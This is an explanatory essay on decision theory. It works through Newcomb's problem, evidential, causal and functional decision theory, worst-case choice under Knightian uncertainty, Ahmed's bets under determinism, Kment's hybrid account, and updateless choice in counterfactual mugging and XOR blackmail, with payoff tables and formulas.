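# Acausal influence and adversarial nature: how a choice can appear to change facts already fixed

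## Choices, predictions and nature as a player

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know every relevant fact. The agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A Predictor is a party that forecasts the agent's choice and fixes some fact according to that forecast before the agent chooses. Here the Predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Its forecasts have nearly always been right, whether it makes them by scanning brains, running a simulation or studying past behaviour. The agent knows all this.

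The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960. Philosophers learned of it from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Schmidtz and Wright reconstruct the essay's purpose in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower row pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. If the box is empty, the friend advises taking both boxes, since that secures at least the $1,000. The friend gives the same advice if the box is full, so the agent can work it out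 without hearing it.

And yet the opaque box seems to depend on a choice that comes after the Predictor filled it. Of the people who played before, almost all who took one box left with a million, and most who took both left with a thousand. An agent on the point of taking both boxes therefore has good reason to think the opaque one is empty, and an agent on the point of taking one has good reason to think it is full. Schmidtz and Wright show how much hangs on the way one draws the table. Suppose the columns stand for the Predictor's success instead of its forecast:

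| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row is better in both columns, and the left-hand column is much more likely. Both tables describe the same boxes and the same money, but they differ in what stays constant while the agent compares its options. If the content of the box is held constant, switching from one box to two gains $1,000. If the Predictor's success or failure is held constant instead, the same switch costs $999,000 when the Predictor is right and gains $1,001,000 when it is wrong.

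If the second comparison is the right one, the content of the box depends on the choice even though the choice does not cause it. This is called acausal influence, meaning that a fact depends on an agent's choice or policy but not through any effect of the choice.

### Acts and policies

An act is what an agent does on one occasion, while a policy is a rule for what it does in every situation it might meet, including those that never arise. The statistician Abraham Wald used the example of quality control, where an inspector tests a sample of, say, ten items from a lot of manufactured goods and then accepts or rejects the lot. Accepting the lot is an act. "Accept if at most one of the ten is defective, and otherwise reject" is a policy, because it gives a response to every possible count of defective items from zero to ten, although the inspector will see only one count. In *Statistical Decision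 Functions*, Wald (1950) treated the statistician as choosing among rules of this kind.

In Newcomb's problem the agent faces only one situation, so its policy has a single entry and the distinction between choosing a policy and choosing an action hardly matters. It would matter a great deal if the opaque box were made of glass, because the agent would see whether the box held a million or was empty before choosing, and its policy would need a response to each case. With two possible responses in each case, there are four policies. A Predictor that forecast the whole policy could decide whether to fill the box based on what the agent would do in a case it never faces.

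The distinction also allows the disposition to one-box and the act of one-boxing to be judged differently in the original problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a defender of two-boxing can accept that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, since the disposition would prompt a favourable forecast, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose.

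### The two formulas

The argument for two-boxing has the same form as a well-known bad argument. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she had better not study. All sides agree that her mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it more likely. The two main theories of rational choice differ on what "makes it more likely" has to mean for an argument of this form to fail.

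Both theories use expected utility, which is an average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, with each value weighted by a probability. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that acts should be ranked by how good the world is expected to be, given that the act is performed. In symbols:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over the possible states S. P(S | A) is the probability of the state on the condition that the agent performs act A, and u(A, S) is the value of the outcome when A meets S. Take utility to be proportional to money, and suppose the agent is 95% confident that the forecast was right whichever act it performs. Then:

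V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it has the higher value whenever the agent's confidence in the forecast exceeds 50.05%, so the Predictor does not need to be very accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that acts should be ranked by what they would cause, with everything outside their causal reach held fixed. The philosopher David Lewis gave it this form in 1981:

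U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The probability P(K) carries no condition on A, and this is the whole difference between the formulas. In Newcomb's problem there are two such accounts, one with the million already in the box and one without it. Write p for the agent's probability that the million is there:

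U(one box) = 1,000,000 × p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. Other versions of CDT replace Lewis's K with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, then S would hold". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they agree about this case.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described V as measuring an act's value as news and U as measuring its power to bring about what the agent wants. In the student's case, studying does well on both measures, because it is good news about the exam and also helps her pass it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is excellent news about the box but does nothing to fill it. After more than fifty years of argument, philosophers still disagree about which quantity a rational agent should maximise.

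The 95% has to be the probability that the forecast was right given what the agent does, and a track record may not supply that directly. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with observing that the reverse probability, that the agent acts as forecast given the forecast, is a different number. Suppose 90% of the Predictor's forecasts of each kind come true, but it forecasts one-boxing for only one player in a hundred. Then only about 8% of the players who one-box find the million. EDT would still favour one-boxing (an expected payoff of roughly $83,000 against $2,100), but the link between act and box is much weaker than "90% accurate" suggests.

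### Nature as a player

In Newcomb's problem, another agent moves before the chooser. Statisticians have long found it useful to imagine such an agent in situations where there is none. Wald considered a statistician who knows only that the probability distribution generating the data belongs to a certain class. He showed that this problem can be read as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* describes a version in which nature, the first player, picks the random process behind the data, and the statistician, the second player, picks a decision rule. Nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. Nature has no real interest in the result, but treating it as an opponent helps find the rule whose largest expected loss is as small as possible.

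Gilboa and Schmeidler note that Wald recommended this approach for an experimenter who has no prior distribution over the possibilities or does not know it. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability is called Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and economists also call it ambiguity. Townsend, Hunt and Rady write in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* that Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* has shaped thinking about the limits of foresight in business for more than a century.

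An agent in this position can work with a credal set, a set of probability distributions all of which it treats as admissible. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, then tells it to choose the option whose lowest expected value over the admissible distributions is highest. With C for the credal set, the agent chooses the act A that maximises

min over P in C of Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

A stallholder must decide tonight what to bring to market tomorrow. A full load of umbrellas earns $100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. A full load of sunhats earns $100 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. Half a load of each earns $50 either way. The stallholder has seen conflicting forecasts and will say only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 70%. Expected earnings change in a straight line with the chance of rain, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

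| | Chance of rain 40% | Chance of rain 70% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | $40 | $70 | $40 |
| Sunhats | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Half of each | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The worst-case rule selects the mixed load. No single probability of rain would make that load strictly the best, because above 50% umbrellas earn more, below 50% sunhats earn more, and at exactly 50% all three loads tie. An agent who follows the rule can therefore choose options that an expected-utility maximiser with one definite probability would never strictly prefer.

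Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave the rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Motivated by Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle about bets on an urn of unknown composition, they listed conditions on an agent's preferences and proved that an agent meets them exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some credal set. The distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. The stallholder's half-and-half load appeals for this reason, since each half makes up for the other when the other does badly. The theorem doesn't require the agent to believe that nature is hostile, because the opponent is just a way of picturing the agent's preferences.

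An agent with a credal set can also apply a stricter test, which *Objective and Subjective Rationality* presents alongside the rule. Under this test, one act beats another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every admissible distribution. None of the stallholder's three loads beats any other in this way, so the stallholder could not rank them by this test alone.

The worst-case rule is also less cautious than its name suggests, because it takes the minimum over distributions but still uses expected value within each one. The essay *Knightian uncertainty* criticizes the rule with a game in which an agent must open drawer A or drawer B of a cabinet. The cabinet is one of two kinds, and the agent has no probability for which. Drawer B holds $2 in the first kind and $10 in the second. Drawer A loses $1,000 with a probability of 99% and otherwise pays $99,300 in the first kind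 or $99,500 in the second, so its expected value is $3 or $5. The lowest expected value is $3 for A and $2 for B, so an agent following the rule opens A and accepts a 99% chance of losing $1,000, although B guarantees at least $2.

The same essay objects that an agent who follows the rule must keep treating nature as an enemy, however good the outcomes it observes. This is a serious objection if the agent's credal set never changes in response to observations. If experience narrows the set, the worst admissible case moves closer to the others and the objection becomes much weaker.

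### Two sources of the same appearance

Adversarial nature is the worst-case rule pictured as an opponent who picks the admissible facts that are worst for the agent. In the stallholder's table, the worst case for umbrellas is a 40% chance of rain, and the worst case for sunhats is a 70% chance. Read as beliefs, these numbers would mean that packing sunhats tonight makes rain tomorrow more likely, even if tomorrow's weather is already beyond anyone's control. EDT also evaluates each act using a different probability for a fact that the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, it puts the probability of a million in the box at 95% if the agent takes one box and 5% if the agent takes both.

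A written record would distinguish the two cases. A stallholder who noted the load and the weather every market day for years would, barring coincidence, find no connection between them, because the varying chance of rain exists only in the calculation. A record of Newcomb players, some of whom took one box and some both, would show a strong connection between choice and contents, whatever each player's reasoning. But some situations involve both prediction and an adversary, as when a Predictor uses its forecasts to harm the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and choice begun by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, deliberately uses a worst-case opponent to represent a Predictor. Analyzing any problem in which a choice appears to affect a settled fact therefore requires checking whether the fact really depends on the choice or only appears to because of the method of evaluation.

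## Whether the choice changes the past or only reveals it

Suppose an agent takes only the opaque box and finds the million. There are at least four ways to describe the link between its choice and what the Predictor did earlier:

- The choice altered the past, so that a box which had been empty came to have been full.
- The choice caused the Predictor to fill the box.
- If the agent had taken both boxes, the Predictor would have left the opaque one empty.
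- The choice is evidence that the Predictor filled the box.

Nobody in the debate needs to claim that the choice changed the past. That would require yesterday to have happened twice, once with an empty box and once with a full one. Nobody can change the future in this sense either. Only one tomorrow happens, and a person who shuts a window before a storm helps to make it one with a dry floor. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past. If he is right, "you can't change the past" is a poor argument against one-boxing, because "you can't change the future" would be an equally good argument against shutting the window.

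The other three claims are easier to confuse with one another, but they are distinct. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm but does not cause one. An act can also cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment imagines a government department that will improve the world tomorrow if anyone presses either of two buttons today. Mary is certain to press hers tonight. If the agent presses the other button first, doing so causes the improvement, but the world would have improved anyway because of Mary. An agent who cares only about the improvement has no reason to press, so causing a good result cannot be what makes an act worth choosing.

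Nearly everyone accepts that one-boxing is evidence that the box is full. They disagree about whether its contents would have been different had the agent chosen differently, and whether that matters. Each position depends on what the agent holds fixed when it imagines acting otherwise.

### Holding the past fixed

A causalist, meaning a defender of CDT, says that the box would have held the same amount whatever the agent did. This claim relies on an account of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened) that David Lewis published in 1979. To work out what would have followed if the agent had taken both boxes, Lewis holds the history of the world fixed until just before the choice, changes events just enough for the agent to take both, and lets the laws of nature run from there. Philosophers call this a non-backtracking reading, because a difference in the present does not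 imply a difference in the past. If the laws and the earlier history had already guaranteed one-boxing, the change requires a small violation of the laws, which Lewis called a miracle.

On this reading, the agent holds fixed everything before the choice, including the forecast, and this justifies the dominance argument. Causalists trust dominance when the agent's choice would not affect which state obtains. The contents of the box meet this condition, but the exam result of a student who decides not to study does not, because studying affects the result.

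Nozick supported the causalist view with a case that Schmidtz and Wright call Academic Disease. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is genetically linked to an inclination for academic work. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but choosing athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father and that he will not get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to give up the academic career for that reason, since nothing Joe does now affects who his father is. Causalists object to giving up the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem on the same grounds.

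Versions of the puzzle usually stipulate that no influence runs backwards, and the case for two-boxing requires the agent to be almost certain of this. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, but only one if they could not rule out an influence. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time and the choice does influence the forecast, one-boxing is better by $799,000. If there is no influence, two-boxing is better by $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff once the agent gives influence a probability above 1 in 800.

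### The richer one-boxers

Evidentialists, who defend EDT, find it strange to call two-boxing the rational way to pursue money when two-boxers usually end up much poorer than one-boxers.

Causalists answer that the two groups never had the same opportunities. Almost every one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 and took $1,000,000, while almost every two-boxer could have had at most $1,000 and took it. On this view, the Predictor gives better options to people who will choose irrationally. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) illustrates the reply with the rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which would be a bad rule even if a Predictor enriched exactly those who followed it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's problem is like this. Its Predictor responds only to the act it forecasts, whatever the reasoning behind it, so anyone can get the million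 by predictably taking one box.

Neither side wins this exchange outright. The players' opportunities are unequal only if we hold the contents of each box fixed when comparing them, and evidentialists deny that this is the right comparison. But comparing average winnings assumes that a statistical link between act and outcome is relevant to the choice, and Joe's case was meant to show that such a link can be irrelevant.

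When an agent following EDT imagines an act, it holds fixed the correlations it believes in, including accidental ones. Yudkowsky and Soares show how this can go wrong with an agent that must choose between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so EDT favours the $1. The problem arises only if the agent starts with this odd belief, but its own choices will then confirm the belief and never correct it.

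The best known attempt to save EDT from verdicts like the one Nozick called wild is Ellery Eells's "tickle defence". Joe can presumably feel his own inclination towards academic work. Once he has taken that feeling into account, his choice of career gives him no further evidence about his genes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this kind of defence also produces a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who adopts it may lose the million that made EDT attractive.

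### One procedure with two outputs

Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure instead of its physical acts. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but if both calculators work, it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say that both systems subjunctively depend on it. A Predictor with an accurate model of the agent, such as a simulation, computes the same function as the agent, so its forecast and the agent's choice are two outputs of one procedure.

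They express the difference from CDT with an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The operator, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it according to a diagram, and leaves the rest alone. If the agent has made no observations, CDT selects the act a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a))

and FDT selects the a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

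Here E is the expected value of V, the value of the outcome. P is the agent's probability distribution, G is the diagram of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's own procedure. The CDT diagram has no arrow from the act to the forecast, while the FDT diagram has arrows from the procedure's output to both the act and the forecast. With a 99% accurate Predictor, the expected value under FDT is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

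EDT gives the same two figures, so the theories differ only in other cases. In a world where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for tobacco, and smoking itself is harmless, the lesion does not compute anything about the agent. The FDT diagram therefore has no arrow from the agent's procedure to the cancer, and an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a CDT agent would treat the two problems differently if it could commit early enough. It would commit to one-boxing before the Predictor made its forecast, because the commitment would cause a favourable forecast, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would do nothing for its health.

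An agent following FDT need not believe that a signal travels back in time. It holds fixed whatever does not depend on its procedure and lets the forecast vary with the act. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the dominance argument gives CDT no independent support, since every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance. They are right that dominance cannot settle whether to hold the contents of the box constant, and two-boxing dominates only if one does. A causalist has to defend holding them constant on other grounds, such as Joe's case.

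FDT's main difficulty is that it asks the agent to suppose something impossible. A deterministic procedure has only one output for a given input, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one sum. If the procedure returns "one box", then "the procedure returns two boxes" is mathematically false. It is true in no possible world, so Lewis's method of keeping history fixed and letting events diverge cannot be applied. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They consider letting the agent ask what would happen if it used another procedure, but the Predictor modelled the procedure the agent actually has, so the agent would still have to imagine that procedure behaving differently.

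Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also only has to work out how other people's forecasts would vary with its output, which humans seem to do fairly well. They add that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world, where only one act was ever going to happen but the agent still has to imagine the others.

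The comparison with mathematicians covers only part of the problem, because nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas an agent following FDT may be nearly certain of its own output while still comparing the alternatives. FDT also requires the diagram as an input, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such diagrams from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Everyone can agree where the arrows go when the Predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but when it relies on rough statistics about similar people, FDT's advice depends on an arrow that nobody yet has a general method for drawing.

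### Backtracking and backward causation

Another way to resist the dominance argument is to reject Lewis's reading of "would have". In 1981 Terence Horgan argued that ordinary speech also allows a backtracking reading. Someone who looks out at a dry street may say that if it were wet, it would have rained in the night, inferring a different past from a different present. In Newcomb's problem, this reading holds the Predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the forecast vary, so if the agent had taken both boxes, the opaque one would have been empty. Horgan thought this was the right reading for an agent facing a Predictor who almost never errs. Causalists can accept that the reading exists but deny that it should guide action. Horgan later described the dispute as a stalemate.

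A bolder response is that the choice causes the forecast. In the 1950s Michael Dummett argued that there was no philosophical objection to an effect that comes before its cause. Max Black replied with what became known as the bilking argument. Anyone who had already observed the effect could decide not to produce the cause, which would break the supposed connection. Dummett's later work suggests that this argument applies only if the agent can find out what happened independently of what it intends to do. In Newcomb's problem the agent can't, because the box is opaque until the agent has chosen. A transparent box would allow a bilking test, and it raises separate questions about how to choose after seeing the evidence.

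Huw Price reaches a similar conclusion differently, by tying causation to an agent's point of view. On his account, roughly, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for an agent to bring about the second. If one-boxing is an effective way to get the million, it causes the box to be full, and a follower of CDT should one-box too. But then we can't use causation to settle the argument, because we must know which acts are effective before we know what causes what. Kment, like most writers on the puzzle, stipulates that there is no backward causation. Someone who accepts Price's account and favours one-boxing would have to say that this stipulation conflicts with the rest of the puzzle.

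### Betting on the past and on the laws

The puzzle can arise without the Predictor and its extraordinary powers. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised cases that instead assume determinism, the view that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens afterwards.

In Kment's version of the bet on the past, an agent must either raise its arm or leave it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that the arm stays down. The agent is certain that determinism is true and that it has no causal influence on the past or the laws. Each act counts as a bet on P:

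| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave the arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising the arm pays $9 more in each column. Because P concerns yesterday and the laws, a follower of CDT assigns it the same probability p whichever act it considers:

U(raise) = 10 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(leave down) = 1 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10

So CDT favours raising the arm. But if the agent raises its arm, P is false and it loses $1, and if it leaves its arm down, P is true and it gains $1. The other two combinations in the table can't occur. Kment compares raising the arm to betting that one is not making that very bet. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed presents the problem through a woman, Suzie, who believes she is free to take either bet although earlier causes determine which one she takes. He argues that she should take the bet CDT tells her to refuse.

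This case is harder for causalists than Newcomb's problem. Joe can sensibly hold his parentage fixed while he considers each career, because he could become an academic and still turn out to be Tom's son, whereas nobody can raise an arm that the past and the laws guarantee will stay down. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the difficulty in *Decision-making under determinism*. CDT seems to require the agent to hold the past and the laws fixed, because it controls neither. But under determinism they together entail the act, so the agent cannot hold both fixed while varying what it does. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, draws the same conclusion from the standard theory of counterfactuals, which implies that if the present were different, either the laws would have failed or the distant past would have been different.

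Lewis's reading holds the past fixed and lets the laws differ, and Ahmed has a second case that exploits this. Let L be a set of deterministic laws that the agent is confident are true. Adam Elga's version, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, suggests Newtonian mechanics as an example. The agent can assert L or deny it, and it wants only to say something true, so it should assert L. But if asserting L would be true, then L and the past guarantee that the agent asserts L. For the agent to deny L with the same past, L would have to be false, and the denial would then be true. So whenever asserting L would be true, denying it would be true too. On Lewis's reading, CDT can therefore never rank the assertion above the denial, however confident the agent is in L.

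The obvious repair is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. Cian Dorr has argued that in a deterministic world the past does depend counterfactually on the present, and Schwarz observes that a version of CDT built on Dorr's account gives the verdicts Ahmed wants. The past could differ very slightly, perhaps only in the positions of particles, so this view does not automatically imply that the Predictor would have filled the box differently. Kment answers with another bet, changing P to say that the laws and the state the universe actually had yesterday together guarantee that the arm stays down. An agent who holds the laws fixed must also hold the new P fixed, since it specifies one definite past state. Raising the arm dominates again, and the agent again loses a dollar.

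In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson defend CDT by blaming the standard way of judging counterfactuals, on which deterministic laws would be different if the agent acted otherwise. One of their two proposed repairs adds impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are exactly as they are but the agent acts differently. This helps with the bet on the laws. It also means that some causalists now rely on impossible suppositions, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that theirs is not the only theory that needs them. But the bet on the past remains a problem, because if the past and the laws are the same in every alternative, so is the truth value of P, and raising the arm still dominates.

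For that case, Sandgren and Williamson have a separate rule that tells the agent to ignore any outcome it is certain would break the laws. Kment constructs a bet in which this rule doesn't help. Yesterday, out of the agent's sight, someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Leaving it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each act is compatible with both winning and losing, so the rule excludes no outcomes. If p is the probability of P, the calculation favors raising the arm, giving it a 0.6p + 0.4 chance of winning, compared with 0.6p for leaving it down. But P is false if the agent raises its arm and true if it doesn't, so raising the arm has a 40% chance of winning and leaving it down has a 60% chance.

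James Joyce, a leading causalist, defends the original recommendation in a similar case where the agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain. He says that if the past and the laws settle the act, the agent does not really face a choice, so it should evaluate its options on the assumption that they are open. Kment doubts that determinism rules out real choices, because the past might determine an act by determining that the agent deliberates and decides on it. Kment also describes a bet on determinism. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it pays $1 if it is false and loses $1,000,000 if it is true. An agent who considers only the possibility that its options are open would bet against determinism to win $1, even if it was nearly sure that determinism was true.

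Elga argues that the conflict arises for every theory that evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging over the outcomes, not just for particular formulations of CDT. As Fusco summarises the dilemma, no way of supposing an act can both give the intuitive answer about betting on the laws and recommend two-boxing in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws. EDT avoids the dilemma by recommending one-boxing. FDT seems to favour leaving the arm down in the bet on the past, because what yesterday's state guarantees about the arm depends on what the agent's procedure returns. However, Yudkowsky and Soares do not work through Ahmed's cases.

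### Kment's account

Kment tries to keep what is right in both EDT and CDT. He defines the unaffected facts as those that are not causal consequences of the agent's decision. They include the laws and, if there is no backward causation, the whole past. When the agent imagines an act, it must remain certain of every fact it was already certain was unaffected. An act's value is then the value of the outcome in possible worlds where the agent performs it and all the unaffected facts are as they actually are.

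Under determinism, the facts an act doesn't affect may rule the act out, leaving no possible world that contains both. Lewis's method then uses the nearest approximation, which requires changing the laws. Kment instead has the agent assume, when evaluating each act, that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. Because the agent doesn't know every detail of the past, it can consider only the pasts that would permit the act. In the bet on the past, P is false in every past that permits raising the arm and true in every past that permits leaving it down, so raising the arm has a value of −$1 and leaving it down has a value of $1.

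It follows that the agent's view of determinism decides which of the two older theories it should use. Let d be the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does A, given that A is compatible with them. Then:

U(A) = d × (EDT value of A if those facts settle the act) + (1 − d) × (CDT value of A if they do not)

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that the past and the laws of nature settle its choice should take one box, but an agent who is certain that they do not should take both, even if the Predictor is extremely reliable.

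Kment must therefore reject the dominance principle in its usual form, which requires only that the states in the columns would be the same whichever act the agent chose. On Lewis's reading, the bet on the past meets that condition, so the principle gives the wrong answer. Kment adds the condition that each state must have the same probability whether the agent assumes that one act is possible or that the other is. P fails this test because its probability is 0 if raising the arm is possible and 1 if leaving it down is possible. The contents of the opaque box pass the test, and the argument for two-boxing stands, if the agent is certain that its choice is undetermined, but they fail if the agent is certain of determinism.

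One objection is that a tiny change in the agent's beliefs can reverse Kment's recommendation. Suppose the Predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent is certain that the past gave its choice a 99% chance, Kment's values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, and they stay the same if the chance rises to 99.9% or 99.99%. Once the agent is certain that the past settles the choice completely, they jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because the probabilities that matter are those the agent assigns on the assumption that each act is possible, and these jump at the same point. As long as both acts are possible, the agent learns nothing about the box by assuming that one of them is. Under strict determinism, only the act that the agent will actually perform is possible, so an agent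 who assumes that an act is possible can be 99% sure what the box contains.

The reply explains the source of the jump, but it may not remove the feeling that such a small difference should matter less. For an agent who is unsure about determinism, the formula favors one-boxing once the agent's probability for determinism passes about 0.2%, given the same figures and assuming the two acts are equally likely if determinism is true. So on Kment's account, anyone who gives determinism even a 1% chance should take one box, although the Predictor filled or emptied that box long ago.

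## Choosing after the evidence has arrived

In Newcomb's problem and in Ahmed's bets, the agent's choice seems to affect a fact the agent doesn't know. EDT relies on that ignorance, because one-boxing is good news only to someone who hasn't looked in the box. If the agent has already seen the fact, any argument for taking the Predictor's forecast into account has to work differently.

### A coin, a glass box and a letter

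Vladimir Nesov described a case of this kind on the discussion site LessWrong, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). A Predictor known to be honest tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only when the Predictor reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money, so it had no chance to commit in advance. It will never meet the Predictor again. Nesov adds that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of a quantum multiverse, so the agent can't assume that a copy in another branch is collecting the prize.

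As an act, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. As a policy, judged before the toss, paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and refusing is worth nothing. The Predictor doesn't have to be very good for this to hold. Paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point.

The Transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, puts the million behind glass. The Predictor, who is right 99% of the time, filled the second box if it forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent looks and sees the million. Taking both boxes now yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, with no uncertainty about either figure. Judged in advance, the four possible policies compare as follows:

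| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The best policy is to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. How the agent responds to an empty box hardly matters, because the Predictor decides based only on how the agent would respond to a full one.

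XOR blackmail, devised by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, is named after the logical operator meaning "one or the other but not both". An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and infallible Predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends the agent a letter if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on reading the letter, but not both. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains this rule. The agent has just received it.

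Let p be the chance of termites before any letter arrives. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter only when the house is free of termites. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets it only when the house has them. So:

Expected loss from paying = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Expected loss from refusing = p × $1,000,000

A policy of paying adds (1 − p) × $1,000 to the expected loss and saves nothing. If p is 1%, the expected loss is $10,990 for someone who pays and $10,000 for someone who refuses. The payer receives a letter in 99 cases out of 100, and the refuser in 1 out of 100.

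EDT and CDT agents evaluate the act of paying differently. Given the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites, and refusing proves that it has them. An EDT agent therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. A CDT agent holds the probability of termites constant, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has them. Whatever that probability is, paying makes the agent $1,000 poorer, so the agent refuses.

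### Where the theories part

Updateless choice means choosing the policy that looks best before any evidence arrives, and following it afterwards. It agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem and with CDT in XOR blackmail, and disagrees with both in the other two cases. For counterfactual mugging, LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdicts as the table.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Updateless choice |
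|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Counterfactual mugging, after the request | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, after seeing the million | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

It may seem odd that EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, since both rest on a forecast of the agent's choice. The reason is that EDT uses everything the agent knows when it chooses. If O is what the agent has observed, the full formula is

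V(A) = Σ P(S | A, O) × u(A, S)

In Newcomb's problem, O leaves the content of the box open, so the act can still raise or lower the probability of the million. In counterfactual mugging, O includes the fact that the coin landed tails. Paying is still strong evidence that the Predictor would forecast payment, but that forecast earns money only on heads, and the probability of heads is now zero whatever the agent does. O also settles whether the million is in the glass box. In XOR blackmail, the letter leaves it uncertain whether there are termites, so an EDT agent again chooses the act that would be the best news about them.

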